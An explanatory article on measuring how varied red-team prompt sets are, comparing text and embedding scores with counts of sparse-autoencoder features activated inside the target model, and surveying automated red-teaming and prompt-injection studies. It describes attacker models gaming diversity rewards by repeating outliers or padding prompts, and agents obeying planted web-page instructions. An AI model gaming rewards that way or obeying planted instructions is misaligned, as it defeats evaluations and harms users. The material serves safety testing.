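# Measuring the diversity of red-team prompts by what they activate inside the target model

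## What is measured and why it needs the model's internals

Red-teaming is the practice of deliberately attacking an AI system to find out how it fails. Attacks on language models are usually prompts. A red team, made up of people, other language models or both, writes a set of prompts (the prompt set), sends them to the model under test (the target model) and checks the replies for harmful content. A useful prompt set is diverse, meaning that it contains many different kinds of attack. The number of prompts is a poor measure of diversity because prompts can repeat each other. Researchers have mostly compared the prompts' wording instead, but some now look at what the prompts activate inside the target model.

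### What a prompt set is for

In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) automated red-teaming by using one language model to write questions for a chatbot with 280 billion parameters and a classifier to flag the chatbot's offensive answers. They wanted diverse questions so that the test would catch different kinds of failure, and they had in mind the failure of Microsoft's chatbot Tay. Microsoft had prepared Tay for many kinds of abuse but overlooked one, and withdrew it after users got it to send racist and sexual tweets to more than 50,000 followers.

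Perez and colleagues found that an attacker can succeed often without finding diverse failures. They first gave a model only a simple written instruction, and its half a million questions drew 18,444 offensive replies from the target chatbot, a rate of 3.7%. They then trained the question-writing model by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for drawing offensive replies, and one version succeeded more than 40% of the time. But 78% of that version's questions contained the word "invisible", as in asking the chatbot what it would do if it were invisible, so although its success rate was over ten times higher, most of the failures it found came from one weakness.

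A thousand prompts that repeat one idea test little, because the target model will probably refuse all of them or comply with all of them. Either way, the results show only whether that one idea works against the model.

Newer attackers lose diversity in the same way. Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, rewarded an attacking model only for success and retrained the defending model on the attacks that got through. After 24 updates of the attacker, the spread of its attacks on any one harmful behavior was between 0.61 and 0.63 of its starting value in all three runs, although in two of them it had first grown to 1.41 and 1.66 times that value. Over the same 24 updates, the attacker's first-attempt success rate against the original defender rose by 58 to 81 percentage points. Tava says the loss of diversity also hurts the defense, because a defender that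 trains on similar attacks has a narrower range of failures to learn from.

Repetition is easy to spot when every prompt contains the word "invisible", but harder when the wording changes and the idea stays the same. *Qwen-Scope* (Qwen Team, 2026) gives two school math problems as an example. One is to find what percentage of Candy's spools of thread are blue, and the other is to find what percentage of Gina's pairs of socks are red. The problems share almost no nouns but require the same calculation. A red team can easily repeat an idea this way by accident, for example by asking the target model to play a character without rules, once aboard a pirate ship and once in a hospital.

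A diversity score computed from the prompts' text, or from an external embedding (a vector that another model produces for the whole text), would be the same whatever model the team was testing. In *Less is Enough*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) object that such scores, when used to choose training data, largely ignore how variation in the data affects the model in question. They instead measure diversity in that model's internal representation.

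### Tokens, layers and activations

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers). The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer updates each token's vector using information from the tokens before it. The vector a layer produces for one token is called an activation.

Qwen3-8B, one of the models in *Qwen-Scope*, has 36 layers, and each layer produces one activation of 4,096 numbers per token. A prompt of 20 tokens therefore produces 720 activations, or almost three million numbers. Most work on internal diversity uses the residual stream, the running vector to which each layer adds its output.

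Hussein, Raval and colleagues (2025) explain in *Mapping LLMs with Sparse Autoencoders* that a single position usually responds to several unrelated things, rather than to one concept such as French text or threats. Counting which of the 4,096 positions have large values would therefore reveal little about what a prompt had activated.

### More features than dimensions

The usual explanation for these mixed responses is superposition, meaning that a network represents more concepts than its activations have dimensions. On this account, each concept corresponds to a direction in activation space, and an activation is the sum of the directions of the concepts present, each multiplied by that concept's strength.

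In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) demonstrated the effect in very small networks. They trained a network to represent five artificial properties of the input in two dimensions and varied how often each property was present. When the properties were always present, the network represented only the two most important ones, at right angles to each other. When each was absent 80% of the time, it represented four, in two pairs, with the two properties in each pair pointing in opposite directions. When each was absent 90% of the time, it represented all five, arranged as a pentagon.

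This arrangement causes interference. Neighboring directions in a pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so a readout along one picks up about 31% of its neighbor's value (the cosine of 72 degrees). If the two properties rarely occur together, the error is rare too, and a nonlinear step can filter out small errors. A space of n dimensions holds only n directions at exact right angles, but the number of directions almost at right angles grows exponentially with n, so larger spaces have far more room.

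How well overlapping concepts can coexist also depends on how one reads them back. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) surveys the theory and works through the smallest case, two properties stored in one dimension, where one property pushes the value up and the other pushes it down. Any linear readout leaves at least half the variance of each property unexplained. A nonlinear readout that takes positive values as one property and negative values as the other is wrong only when both are present, and its error approaches zero as that becomes rarer.

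In these toy cases, the experimenter chose the properties and so knows the true list. Shi and colleagues stress that this list is usually unknown for a trained language model, so researchers have to estimate it from the activations.

### The sparse autoencoder

The most common tool for that estimate is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small separate network that learns to rebuild the target model's activations as sums of a few directions from a large list, called its dictionary. Papers tend to use "feature" for both the concepts inside the target model and the dictionary entries. Using the word only for the entries is safer because we can count only those.

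In the notation of McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, an SAE consists of an encoder and a decoder:

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}})$$

$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Here x is one activation, a vector of n numbers. The encoder multiplies it by a matrix and adds a constant vector, which gives a raw score for each of the M features in the dictionary, where M is much larger than n. The sparsity rule σ then sets most of these scores to zero. The result is f(x), the list of coefficients. A feature is active on a token when its coefficient exceeds a threshold, often zero. The decoder multiplies each coefficient by that feature's direction, a column of the decoder matrix, and adds the results to get x̂, the rebuilt activation.

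Three sparsity rules are in common use:

- **ReLU** sets negative scores to zero and keeps the positive ones. A penalty during training keeps the number of positive scores low.
- **TopK** keeps the k largest scores for each token and sets the others to zero.
- **JumpReLU** gives each feature its own learned threshold. It sets scores below the threshold to zero and leaves higher scores unchanged.

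Suppose five features have raw scores of 2.0, 0.9, 0.6, 0.1 and −0.4. ReLU leaves four of them active, TopK with k = 2 leaves two, and JumpReLU with every threshold at 0.5 leaves three.

Training adjusts both matrices to minimize a loss of the form

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda\, S(f(x))$$

averaged over a large number of activations. The first term is the squared reconstruction error, the part of the activation that the dictionary fails to rebuild. S is the sparsity penalty, and λ sets how much sparsity counts against accuracy. For ReLU, S is the sum of the coefficients (the L1 penalty). For JumpReLU it is the number of coefficients that are not zero (the L0 penalty). TopK needs no penalty because the rule itself fixes the number, as Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, point out.

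The L1 penalty pushes every coefficient toward zero, including the correct ones. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum et al., 2024) introduced JumpReLU SAEs to avoid this. A feature's raw score can be high when its concept is present and low, but still sometimes positive, when it is absent. ReLU lets the low positive scores through as false alarms. Shifting all the scores down removes the false alarms but makes the true coefficients too small. JumpReLU instead uses a threshold, which removes the false alarms without changing the true coefficients. The threshold is hard to train because a tiny change in it usually doesn't change the loss, so the paper estimates its effect on the loss from the scores that fall close to the threshold.

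In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three SAEs on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a production model from Anthropic, with dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. In all three, fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and the reconstructed activations explained at least 65% of the variance in the originals.

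### Dead features and labels

Templeton and colleagues call a dictionary feature dead if it is not active once in a sample of 10 million tokens. About 2% of the features in their smallest dictionary were dead, 35% in the middle one and 65% in the largest, which left about 12 million live features out of 34 million. Gao and colleagues saw up to 90% dead features when they took no countermeasures. They then initialized the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and added a loss term that trains dead features to reconstruct what the live ones miss. With both changes, only 7% of the features in a 16-million-feature dictionary for GPT-4 were dead.

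The share of silent features also depends on the input text. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, examined dictionaries of 131,000 features for Gemma 2 9B using 10 million tokens of web text. In passages of 256 tokens, 15% of the features never activated, compared with 5% in passages of 1,024 tokens, the length used to train the dictionaries. The figure was 1% for short passages from a collection closer to the training data.

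A feature starts out as an unnamed number in a list. To label it, Paulo and colleagues collect passages that activate it, show 40 of them to a language model and ask for a short description of what they have in common. They then test the description. In one version of the test, another model is given the description and a mix of passages and has to identify the ones that activate the feature. They estimate that writing descriptions for a million features costs about $200.

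Some labels fit their features well. Templeton and colleagues found a feature whose strongest activations are almost all references to the Golden Gate Bridge, though it also responds weakly to other landmarks. They found others that respond to security flaws in code, deception, sycophancy and dangerous or criminal content, but they warn against reading much into this, because a model can represent lying without lying. Labels can also be too broad. Gao and colleagues describe a feature that activates at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", yet a description that covers every "stop" still gets a high score. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies by Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), treats a label as a hypothesis to be checked against unseen passages that include near misses. Researchers can count features without labels, but they need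 labels to know which features a prompt set missed.

### Counting what the prompts activate

The proposal in its simplest form is to run every prompt through the target model, record which features activate, and count the distinct ones. *Qwen-Scope* applies it to benchmarks, the standard question collections on which developers compare models, and the same steps work for a prompt set. For a prompt x, let F(x) be the set of features with a coefficient above zero. For a prompt set D of N prompts, the features activated by at least one prompt are the union

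$$F(D) = F(x_1) \cup F(x_2) \cup \dots \cup F(x_N)$$

and the feature count is the size of F(D).

If three prompts activate features {3, 17, 42}, {3, 17, 58} and {9, 60, 71}, their feature count is 7, the number of distinct features across all three. Adding a prompt that rewords the first and activates the same features leaves the count at 7, however different its vocabulary. The count rises to 9 if the added prompt instead activates {3, 80, 95}, because features 80 and 95 are new.

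The method requires access to the target model's activations, so people who can only send prompts to a hosted model and read its replies cannot use it. For models with downloadable weights, much of the tooling already exists. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) lists public dictionaries for Llama 3.1 8B and for several generations of Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen models. The collection from McDougall and colleagues covers every layer of five Gemma 3 models, with versions adapted to the chat models that red teams normally attack. *RACC* (2026) uses a different way to read activations, scoring safety tests by a set of directions that stand for safety-related concepts.

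Three questions remain before a feature count can serve as a measure of diversity.

1. **What should one count?** The Qwen Team read only the last token of each prompt, while Li and colleagues take each feature's highest value over all the tokens. The choice of layer, threshold and dictionary matters too, and two dictionaries for the same layer can differ merely because their training began from different random starting points.
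2. **What should one divide by?** A count of 7,000 means little without a total, or denominator. Dividing by one gives coverage, a percentage, but the total could be the whole dictionary, its live features, or only the features that activate on some separate body of text.
3. **Does the number predict the failures a red team finds?** A prompt set could activate many features that have nothing to do with how the target model goes wrong.

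## Measuring diversity from the text or an external embedding

Red teams were measuring the diversity of their prompts long before anyone counted the features those prompts activate in a model. The older measures need only the prompts' text or an external embedding, so an internal measure is worth the extra work only if it improves on them.

### Word overlap

The simplest scores count n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words. Distinct-n is the number of different n-grams in a prompt set divided by the total number of n-grams. *The Vendi Score* (Friedman and Dieng, 2022) describes it as a standard metric in language processing. The prompts "How do I kill a process?" and "How do I kill a person?" have 12 words in total, 7 of them different, so distinct-1 is 7/12, or 0.58. They have ten two-word runs, 6 of them different, so distinct-2 is 0.6. A value of 1 would mean that no n-gram repeats.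 The score tends to fall as a set grows, because repeated common words raise the total number of n-grams more than the number of different ones.

Self-BLEU adapts BLEU, a score from machine translation. For several values of n, BLEU computes the share of a sentence's n-grams that also occur in a set of reference sentences, then combines these shares into a number between 0 and 1. Self-BLEU scores each prompt using the other prompts in the set as references and averages the results, so a high score means repetition. In the example, each prompt shares with the other 5 of its 6 words, 4 of its 5 two-word runs, 3 of its 4 three-word runs and 2 of its 3 four-word runs. The geometric mean of those shares gives a Self-BLEU of 0.76.

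Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models*, used Self-BLEU both to score finished prompt sets and to train the attacking model. The model received an extra reward when a new prompt overlapped little with its earlier prompts. They added a second reward based on embeddings because Self-BLEU compares the wording of prompts, not their meaning, so a paraphrase in different words scores as new.

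### Distance between embeddings

In an external embedding, prompts with similar meanings should have vectors that point in similar directions. The cosine of the angle between two vectors is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. If every vector x has length 1, the cosine is just the dot product, and the mean cosine distance of k prompts is

$$\bar{d} = \frac{2}{k(k-1)} \sum_{i<j} \left(1 - x_i \cdot x_j\right)$$

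which is one minus the similarity, averaged over all pairs.

An attacker in training can exploit a diversity reward based on a prompt's average distance from all earlier prompts. Suppose it has written 999 prompts on one theme and then finds one at distance 1 from all of them. If it writes that outlier again, the average distance is still 0.999, so the copy earns nearly the full reward. In *DiveR-CT*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2025) found attackers repeating outliers in this way. They changed the reward to use only the 16 most similar earlier prompts, so that repeating a prompt soon earns no diversity reward.

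They also trained a version that kept the average over the whole history. It finished with a higher mean cosine distance than the 16-neighbor version (0.411 against 0.391) but did worse on the other three diversity scores. This is weak evidence, because the gaps in the embedding scores are no larger than the variation between the three training runs, but it is consistent with the expectation that training an attacker on the average mainly improves the average.

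### The Vendi score and effective numbers

Friedman and Dieng took their alternative from ecology, where researchers state the diversity of a population as an effective number of species. A forest with an effective number of 5 is as diverse as one with five equally common species, however many rare ones it also contains. The Vendi score does the same for any items that one can compare in pairs:

1. Choose a similarity function that gives 1 for identical items and 0 for unrelated ones. For prompts this is often the cosine similarity of their embeddings.
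2. Put the similarities of all n prompts into an n-by-n matrix K and divide it by n.
3. Find the eigenvalues λ of K/n. They are never negative and they sum to 1, so one can read them as shares of the set.
4. Take the exponential of their Shannon entropy:

$$\text{VS} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i \lambda_i \ln \lambda_i\Big)$$

Suppose a set has three prompts, two of them identical and the third unrelated. Then

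$$\frac{K}{3} = \frac{1}{3}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 & 0 \\ 1 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The two identical prompts together produce one eigenvalue of 2/3, the third prompt produces 1/3, and the remaining eigenvalue is 0 and adds nothing to the score. The score is exp(−⅔ ln ⅔ − ⅓ ln ⅓), about 1.89. It is slightly below 2 because one of the two distinct prompts appears more often. With 90 copies of one prompt and 10 of another, the score drops to 1.38.

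Once a set of prompts is varied, adding more variety can raise its mean cosine distance only a little, whereas the Vendi score keeps growing. If a large set divides evenly into m unrelated groups, two prompts drawn at random come from different groups with probability 1 − 1/m. Going from two groups to four to eight therefore raises the mean distance from 0.5 to 0.75 to 0.875, while the Vendi score goes from 2 to 4 to 8.

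The mean also misses how differences combine. Friedman and Dieng show this with colored shapes, and the same arithmetic works for prompts that vary in topic and framing. Let two prompts have similarity 1 if they share both, 0.5 if they share one and 0 if they share neither. One set has two role-play prompts about fraud and two hypothetical questions about theft. Another has all four combinations of those topics and framings. The second is plainly the more varied, but the mean distance is the same for both, and the same again for the three-prompt example:

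| Prompt set | Mean distance | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|
| Three prompts, two identical and one unrelated | 0.67 | 1.89 |
| Four prompts, each topic always in the same framing | 0.67 | 2.00 |
| Four prompts, every combination of topic and framing | 0.67 | 2.83 |

A Vendi score can never exceed the number of prompts, so a larger set can score higher through size alone. The user also has to decide how much rare items should count. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) generalizes the formula to a family with an order q:

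$$\text{VS}_q = \Big(\sum_i \lambda_i^{\,q}\Big)^{1/(1-q)}$$

The ordinary score is the limit as q approaches 1. For the three-prompt set, an order of 0.5 gives 1.94, and an infinite order, which depends only on the largest eigenvalue, gives 1.5. Low orders are more sensitive to rare items, so the paper recommends orders between 0.1 and 0.5 for measuring diversity. It recommends the infinite order, which is most sensitive to duplicates, for detecting duplication. A red team worried about one idea taking over its prompt set would want the infinite order.

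### Current practice in red-teaming

In *AutoRISE* (Gautam, Bahramali and Atluri, 2026), a coding agent repeatedly rewrites an attack program and keeps only the changes that raise a score. Attack success makes up 60% of that score. Another 10% is the mean cosine distance between the prompts' embeddings from OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large, and 10% is novelty, the fraction of prompts whose similarity to every prompt from the previous three rounds is below 0.85. The remaining 20% rewards success across harm categories and across target models.

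In one experiment, the agent could add new attack techniques as written templates, and it added seven. Diversity still leveled off near 0.40 regardless of the number of templates, and each new template raised the novelty score for only one or two rounds. The new techniques may have produced similar prompts, or diversity may have leveled off because it was measured as a mean distance, which flattens out even when the number of distinct groups keeps growing. Mean distance alone can't distinguish these explanations, but a Vendi score on the same embeddings would have helped.

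Wang, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming*, reviewed the definitions of diversity used to train attacking models and found two main kinds, Self-BLEU and the cosine distance between sentence embeddings. They object that prompts can score as diverse on either measure while sharing the same kind of attack and harm. They instead use a grid of 14 risk categories by 11 attack styles. One judge model assigns the category from the prompt and the target's reply, and another assigns the style from the prompt. Diversity is the share of the 154 cells that contain at least one prompt.

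On three target models, Wang and colleagues' attackers filled 96% to 98% of the cells. The best earlier attacker in the comparison, whose diversity came from embeddings, filled 74% to 80%. The comparison favors the new method because they trained it on the same cells they then counted. It still shows that spreading prompts out in embedding space can leave a fifth or more of a sensible list of attacks uncovered. The grid itself does not measure variety within a cell or attacks missing from the list.

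Damianakis and Psounis (2026) faced the same circularity in *AutoPI* and tested for it. Their system writes prompt injections, which are instructions planted in material that an AI agent reads, such as a web page. It works through a published list of 34 techniques, and the main diversity score is the share of those techniques that succeed at least once. A system that writes from a list will naturally score well against the same list, so Damianakis and Psounis added embedding scores that don't use it and took two precautions.

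- **Equal sample size.** They compared all attackers on the same number of successful injections, 98 in the main test, and averaged over thousands of random samples of that size.
- **Masked goals.** They replaced the attacker's goal, and any names, addresses or account numbers in it, with placeholders. Otherwise two injections could look different only because they asked for different things.

The benchmark's stock attack is a single template, so its 98 successes differ only in the goal that fills the slot. With the goal masked, their mean distance is 0.00 and their Vendi score is 1.0, as they should be for prompts that all use the same idea.

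The same precautions reduced AutoPI's lead. Its successful attacks covered 31 of the 34 techniques, against 22 for PIMiner, the best rival system. On embeddings from one model, the two systems tied with Vendi scores of 9.7. On embeddings from a second model, PIMiner led with 13.9, while AutoPI scored between 10.6 and 11.8. AutoPI led on both models' embeddings only in the scenarios that the stock attack had failed to break. The embedding scores therefore give some support to AutoPI's greater diversity, but less than the technique count suggests.

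Tava controlled for goals differently, by measuring mean cosine distance only between attacks with the same goal. It also found that longer prompts had more similar embeddings. Before training, the mean distance was 0.24–0.26 for the shortest third of attack pairs and 0.20–0.21 for the longest third. The attacks grew during training, to as much as twice their starting length. When Tava compared only pairs of similar length, the attackers kept 68–72% of their original diversity after training, compared with 61–63% without the correction. The loss is real, but length probably accounts for part of the uncorrected figure. The corrected figure is also approximate, because in two of the three runs nearly all the later pairs fell into the longest length band, which has no upper limit.

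### Where the text and the target disagree

All these scores can reflect differences between prompts that don't affect the target model. Suppose a red team adds a French translation of an existing English prompt. The two share almost no words, so distinct-n rises and Self-BLEU falls. An embedding model trained mainly on English might also place them far apart, while a multilingual one should place them close together. If the target represents both as the same request and refuses both in the same way, the translation adds nothing to the test. The translation might instead expose a weakness in how the target handles French, but a score computed outside the target would be the same in both cases.

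Damianakis and Psounis cite an earlier finding that attackers can inflate embedding distance by changing capitalization or adding irrelevant text to the start of a prompt. This happens when training rewards distance, because such edits are far easier to find than a new kind of attack.

The opposite mistake is to overlook a difference that matters. "How do I kill a process?" is an ordinary question about stopping a program, and "How do I kill a person?" is a request that a safety-trained model should refuse. Their Self-BLEU of 0.76 makes them look like near duplicates. The target has to distinguish them to answer correctly, and if it does, its activations at the last word will differ. A good embedding model should distinguish them too, but how far apart it places them depends on its training objective, which was not to predict refusals.

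Such cases favor measuring inside the target, as Li and colleagues do when they choose training data, but an early attempt at this in red-teaming did poorly. Hong and colleagues compared their novelty rewards with an existing method that rewards an attacker for spreading out the target's own embeddings of its replies. The existing method produced less diverse prompts by both Self-BLEU and embedding distance. They explain that prompts that draw varied replies may be ones the attacker has already used many times. The result counts only slightly against internal measures, because the method measured the diversity of replies rather than prompts, and because Hong and colleagues judged it with the external scores it was meant to replace.

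### When the target cannot tell two inputs apart

A more serious objection is that the target's own representation may be at fault. If a model fails because it does not distinguish two inputs, its activations for them will be nearly the same, so any score computed from those activations will count the two inputs as one.

Prompt injection is a real example. An agent should follow an instruction from its user but ignore the same instruction in a web page. Damianakis and Psounis cite interpretability research which found that models represent planted text as the user's own if it imitates the user's style, even when the markup labels it as tool output. The stronger this confusion, the more likely the attack is to succeed. A person comparing the two inputs would see that they come from different sources, but the model's activations largely don't reflect this difference.

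Two inputs with matching activations can both be worth testing, even if the target gives them the same reply, because that reply can be right for one and wrong for the other. For example, obeying an instruction is correct when it came from the user but a security failure when it came from a web page. A red team that removed inputs as duplicates because their activations matched could keep the harmless version and discard the one that exposes the failure.

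The objection has limits, because two inputs that look alike at one layer can differ at another, and a sensitive enough score would still detect a partial difference. An outside measure can also miss the relevant difference. For example, a text embedding of the planted sentence without the markup around it would miss the source, just as the target does. Still, the two kinds of score fail in different cases, so it is useful to compute both where possible. Pairs that an outside score separates but the target represents alike are good candidates for a check by hand, because some of them will be cases where the target missed the source.

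### Cost, access and the choice of embedding model

Unlike feature counts, scores computed from the text or an external embedding don't require access to the target's activations, so they work on hosted models. Damianakis and Psounis ran their attackers against Claude Haiku 5.5, and Gautam and colleagues tested prompts on 11 models, both without reading activations. The scores also cost little. Two full runs of AutoRISE cost about $116 in fees, mostly for the models that judged the replies, and the cost of embeddings was negligible. Computing the Vendi score of n prompts takes time proportional to n³ in general, but with embeddings of d numbers each, Friedman and Dieng reduce this to d²n, which is practical for large prompt sets.

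Scores computed from the text or an external embedding do not depend on the target, so a team can also use them to compare prompt sets written for different models. Feature counts are not directly comparable across models because each target needs its own feature dictionary.

The scale depends on the embedding model, though, so another model can give a different answer. In the clearest example, AutoPI and PIMiner tied under the first embedding model but PIMiner led under the second, with the same prompts, masking and sample size. The first model had an instruction to represent a text's rhetorical strategy rather than its topic, and the second had no instruction. Because the models also differed, it is unclear which change affected the result. Some conclusions held with both models, including which adaptive attacker was the least diverse.

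Absolute values mean even less across studies. The plateau near 0.40 in AutoRISE doesn't show that its prompts were more diverse than Tava's, which measured 0.22 to 0.24 before training. Gautam and colleagues compared prompts across eight harm categories, while Tava compared them only within a single goal, and the two studies used different embedding models. A mean distance or Vendi score is informative only when compared with another from the same embedding model, computed on a set of the same size with prompts of similar length. Comparing feature counts also requires sets of equal size.

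## Counting the dictionary features a prompt set activates

Before counting the features that a prompt set activates, a red team has to choose which layer to read, which tokens to include, how strongly a feature must respond to count as active, and how to combine the features from a prompt's tokens into one list. Each choice can change the count even if the prompts stay the same, so two counts are comparable only if the same choices were made for both.

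### Which layer

Features in different layers respond to different things. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo et al., 2025) studied features that are active on more than 10% of tokens, mainly in Gemma 2 2B. In the early layers, many of these dense features tracked a token's position in its sentence or paragraph, or whether it was a content word such as a noun or verb. Some in the middle layers tracked the current subject of the text. In the last layers, many influenced the model's output, for example by making it more likely that the next word starts with a certain letter.

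Features for single words also tend to be in early layers. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found 91% of those in GPT-2 Small in the first of its 12 layers. A red team that wants to count ideas rather than wording should therefore start with a middle layer. For example, *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) used layer 50 of the 80 in Llama 3.3 70B to turn documents into lists of features.

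In *Diversity-driven Data Selection for Language Model Tuning through Sparse Autoencoder*, Yang, Nie and colleagues (2025) used features of Llama 3.1 8B to choose training data, and features from the last layer worked better than those from two layers earlier. Both layers are close to the output, so the result is little evidence on whether the last layer would also work better than a middle one.

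### Which tokens

The team should normally count features on the prompt's tokens and leave out the reply. A target that refuses every prompt in similar words would add the same few features each time, while one that complies would add features for whatever it wrote, and longer replies would add more. Those features describe the target's behavior, which the red team already scores separately. Leaving out the reply doesn't change the features counted on the prompt, because each token's activations depend only on that token and the ones before it. To measure how varied the failures are, the team can make a separate count over the replies.

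Some prompt tokens also cause problems. Many models normally take a start token before the text, and activations at the first position can be enormous. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) measured how much of the variation in activations lies along a single direction. In GPT-2 the figure was 96.7% with all tokens and 3.9% without the first position. In Llama 3.1 8B, run without an added start token, leaving out the first position only lowered it from 98.2% to 91.3%, so doing this isn't always enough to remove the effect.

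Dictionaries learn features for these tokens. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) found a family of features that activate strongly on the start token, and these would enter the count for every prompt, whatever its topic. The safe course is to keep the start token in the input and skip its position when counting, because removing the token made every Gemma model tested in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) worse at predicting text.

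Chat templates also put markers around each message, and these activate much the same features in every prompt. It makes sense to skip these positions as well, except perhaps the markers after the user's text. The model processes those after the whole prompt, so their activations may hold information about it that no earlier position has.

### How strong a response counts

The simplest threshold is zero. That suits JumpReLU dictionaries, which have already removed weak responses, but not TopK dictionaries, which can keep small scores. Yang and colleagues used a threshold of 10 for their TopK dictionary, which generally worked better than the other values they tested.

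A threshold of 10 doesn't mean the same thing in every model, though. In *Calibrating Lightweight Sparse Autoencoder Feature Steering*, Joshi, Cintas and Speakman (2025) point out that coefficient sizes differ between model families, and they adjust for this using the mean nonzero coefficient on a set of reference prompts. They were steering models by changing features, but the same idea would work here. A red team could set its threshold at, say, half that mean.

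Some papers use other rules to limit the count. *AuditBench* (2026), which tests methods for finding hidden behaviors in models, keeps only the 50 strongest features at each token. To exclude stray responses when comparing datasets, Jiang and colleagues count a feature for a document only if it is active on more than one token. Joshi and colleagues ignore any feature that fewer than 20 of their reference prompts activate, because they can't estimate its average response reliably. That rule would be a mistake in a diversity measure, because it would remove the features that distinguish unusual prompts.

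### Combining a prompt's tokens

After encoding, each feature has one coefficient per token, but the team needs a single value per prompt. The three common choices are the maximum over tokens, the mean over tokens, and the value at the last token. If a feature has a coefficient of 20 on one token in the middle of a ten-token prompt and zero elsewhere, its maximum is 20, its mean is 2, and its last-token value is 0. With a threshold of 10, the feature counts as active only if the team uses the maximum. With a threshold of zero, the maximum and the mean always select the same features, because coefficients are never negative.

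Only the last token's activation can draw on the whole prompt, so *Follow the Features* (2026), another study that uses features to choose training data, relies on that token. The gain over using the mean was tiny, with the trained model winning 2.24% of comparisons on the AlpacaEval chat benchmark instead of 1.96%. Using the last token also has a weakness for red-teaming, because the last token of a question is usually a question mark or a template marker, and the features active there partly concern what comes next.

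The best choice varies in other tasks. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) found the last token best for detecting environmental content and the maximum best for social and governance content. The maximum did worse than the last token in all six comparisons in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026), but that study fitted its directions to last-token activations before applying them to every token. A sparse autoencoder learns from activations at all positions, so the result doesn't apply to its features.

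*Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) provides a closer parallel, from work on detecting false statements by language models. Taking the maximum of raw activations across tokens did worse than taking the mean in nine of twelve settings. When the detector first extracted features from each token separately, the maximum did better in all twelve. A feature count also extracts features before pooling, which favors the maximum. The maximum also suits red-team prompts because an attack can depend on one phrase in a long text, and an average would dilute it. Jiang and colleagues take the maximum for each feature and then record only whether the feature is active.

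The main problem with taking the maximum is that every extra token gives a feature another chance to activate. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Token Scale*, avoid this by averaging the activations over a span of text and encoding the average once. Their dictionary allows an average of 128 active features per span, whether the span is 32 or 512 tokens long. But this method requires a dictionary trained on averages, and nearly all public ones were trained on single tokens.

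### The union over prompts

The last step is to combine the prompts' lists and count each feature once. Suppose a set has four prompts:

- Prompt A activates {1, 2, 3}.
- Prompt B activates {1, 2, 3}.
- Prompt C activates {1, 4}.
- Prompt D, which is much longer, activates {1, 2, 4, 5, 6, 7}.

The feature count is 7. Prompt B adds no new features, but only D, a long prompt, activates features 5, 6 and 7, so the count would be 4 without it.

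### Longer prompts activate more features

Length has a large effect in real data. In Alpaca, a collection of 52,000 instructions with answers, Yang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.92 between the length of a text and the number of features it activates. They present this as an explanation of an earlier finding that choosing the longest answers makes good training data. The correlation also suggests that a red team could raise its feature count, and so its apparent diversity, just by writing longer prompts.

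Their study is also the fullest test of using feature counts to choose varied text. They trained a TopK dictionary of 131,072 features on the last layer of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, using 10 billion tokens of web text and keeping 128 features per token. They then selected training examples in two ways, both going through the instructions from longest to shortest.

1. **The greedy rule** accepts an example if it activates at least one feature that no accepted example has activated. If a full pass doesn't yield enough examples, the list of features already seen goes back to empty and a new pass begins on the examples that remain.
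2. **The overlap rule** accepts an example if it activates less than 80% of the features seen so far.

Both rules are less strict than they sound. With the number of features used in place of length, the greedy rule picks D and then A from the four prompts above, which together cover all seven features. If the team wants a third prompt, the list resets and the rule picks B, which activates exactly the same features as A. A stricter greedy method would choose, at each step, the example that adds the most new features. This method is proven to cover at least 63% of the most features that any set of the same size could cover.

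The overlap rule compares each example with all the examples accepted so far. Once the accepted examples have activated more than 1.25 times as many features as any remaining example, no remaining example can reach 80% overlap. From then on, the rule accepts every remaining example, in order of length.

Yang and colleagues trained Llama 2 13B on the selected examples and tested it on IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check, such as using a given word three times. They compared their rules with four others: taking the longest instructions, taking the longest answers, adding examples that bring new topic tags, and skipping examples whose embeddings are close to those of examples already chosen. The table gives the percentage of test prompts on which the model followed every instruction, under IFEval's strict scoring.

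| Source and number of examples | Best of the four rivals | Greedy rule | Overlap rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca, 1,000 | 21.6 (embeddings) | 26.8 | 23.5 |
| Alpaca, 3,000 | 30.3 (longest instructions) | 29.8 | 28.8 |
| Alpaca, 5,000 | 27.4 (longest instructions) | 27.0 | 29.0 |
| WizardLM, 1,000 | 25.5 (tags) | 24.8 | 25.8 |
| WizardLM, 3,000 | 30.9 (tags) | 34.8 | 29.8 |
| WizardLM, 5,000 | 32.7 (tags) | 32.0 | 33.5 |

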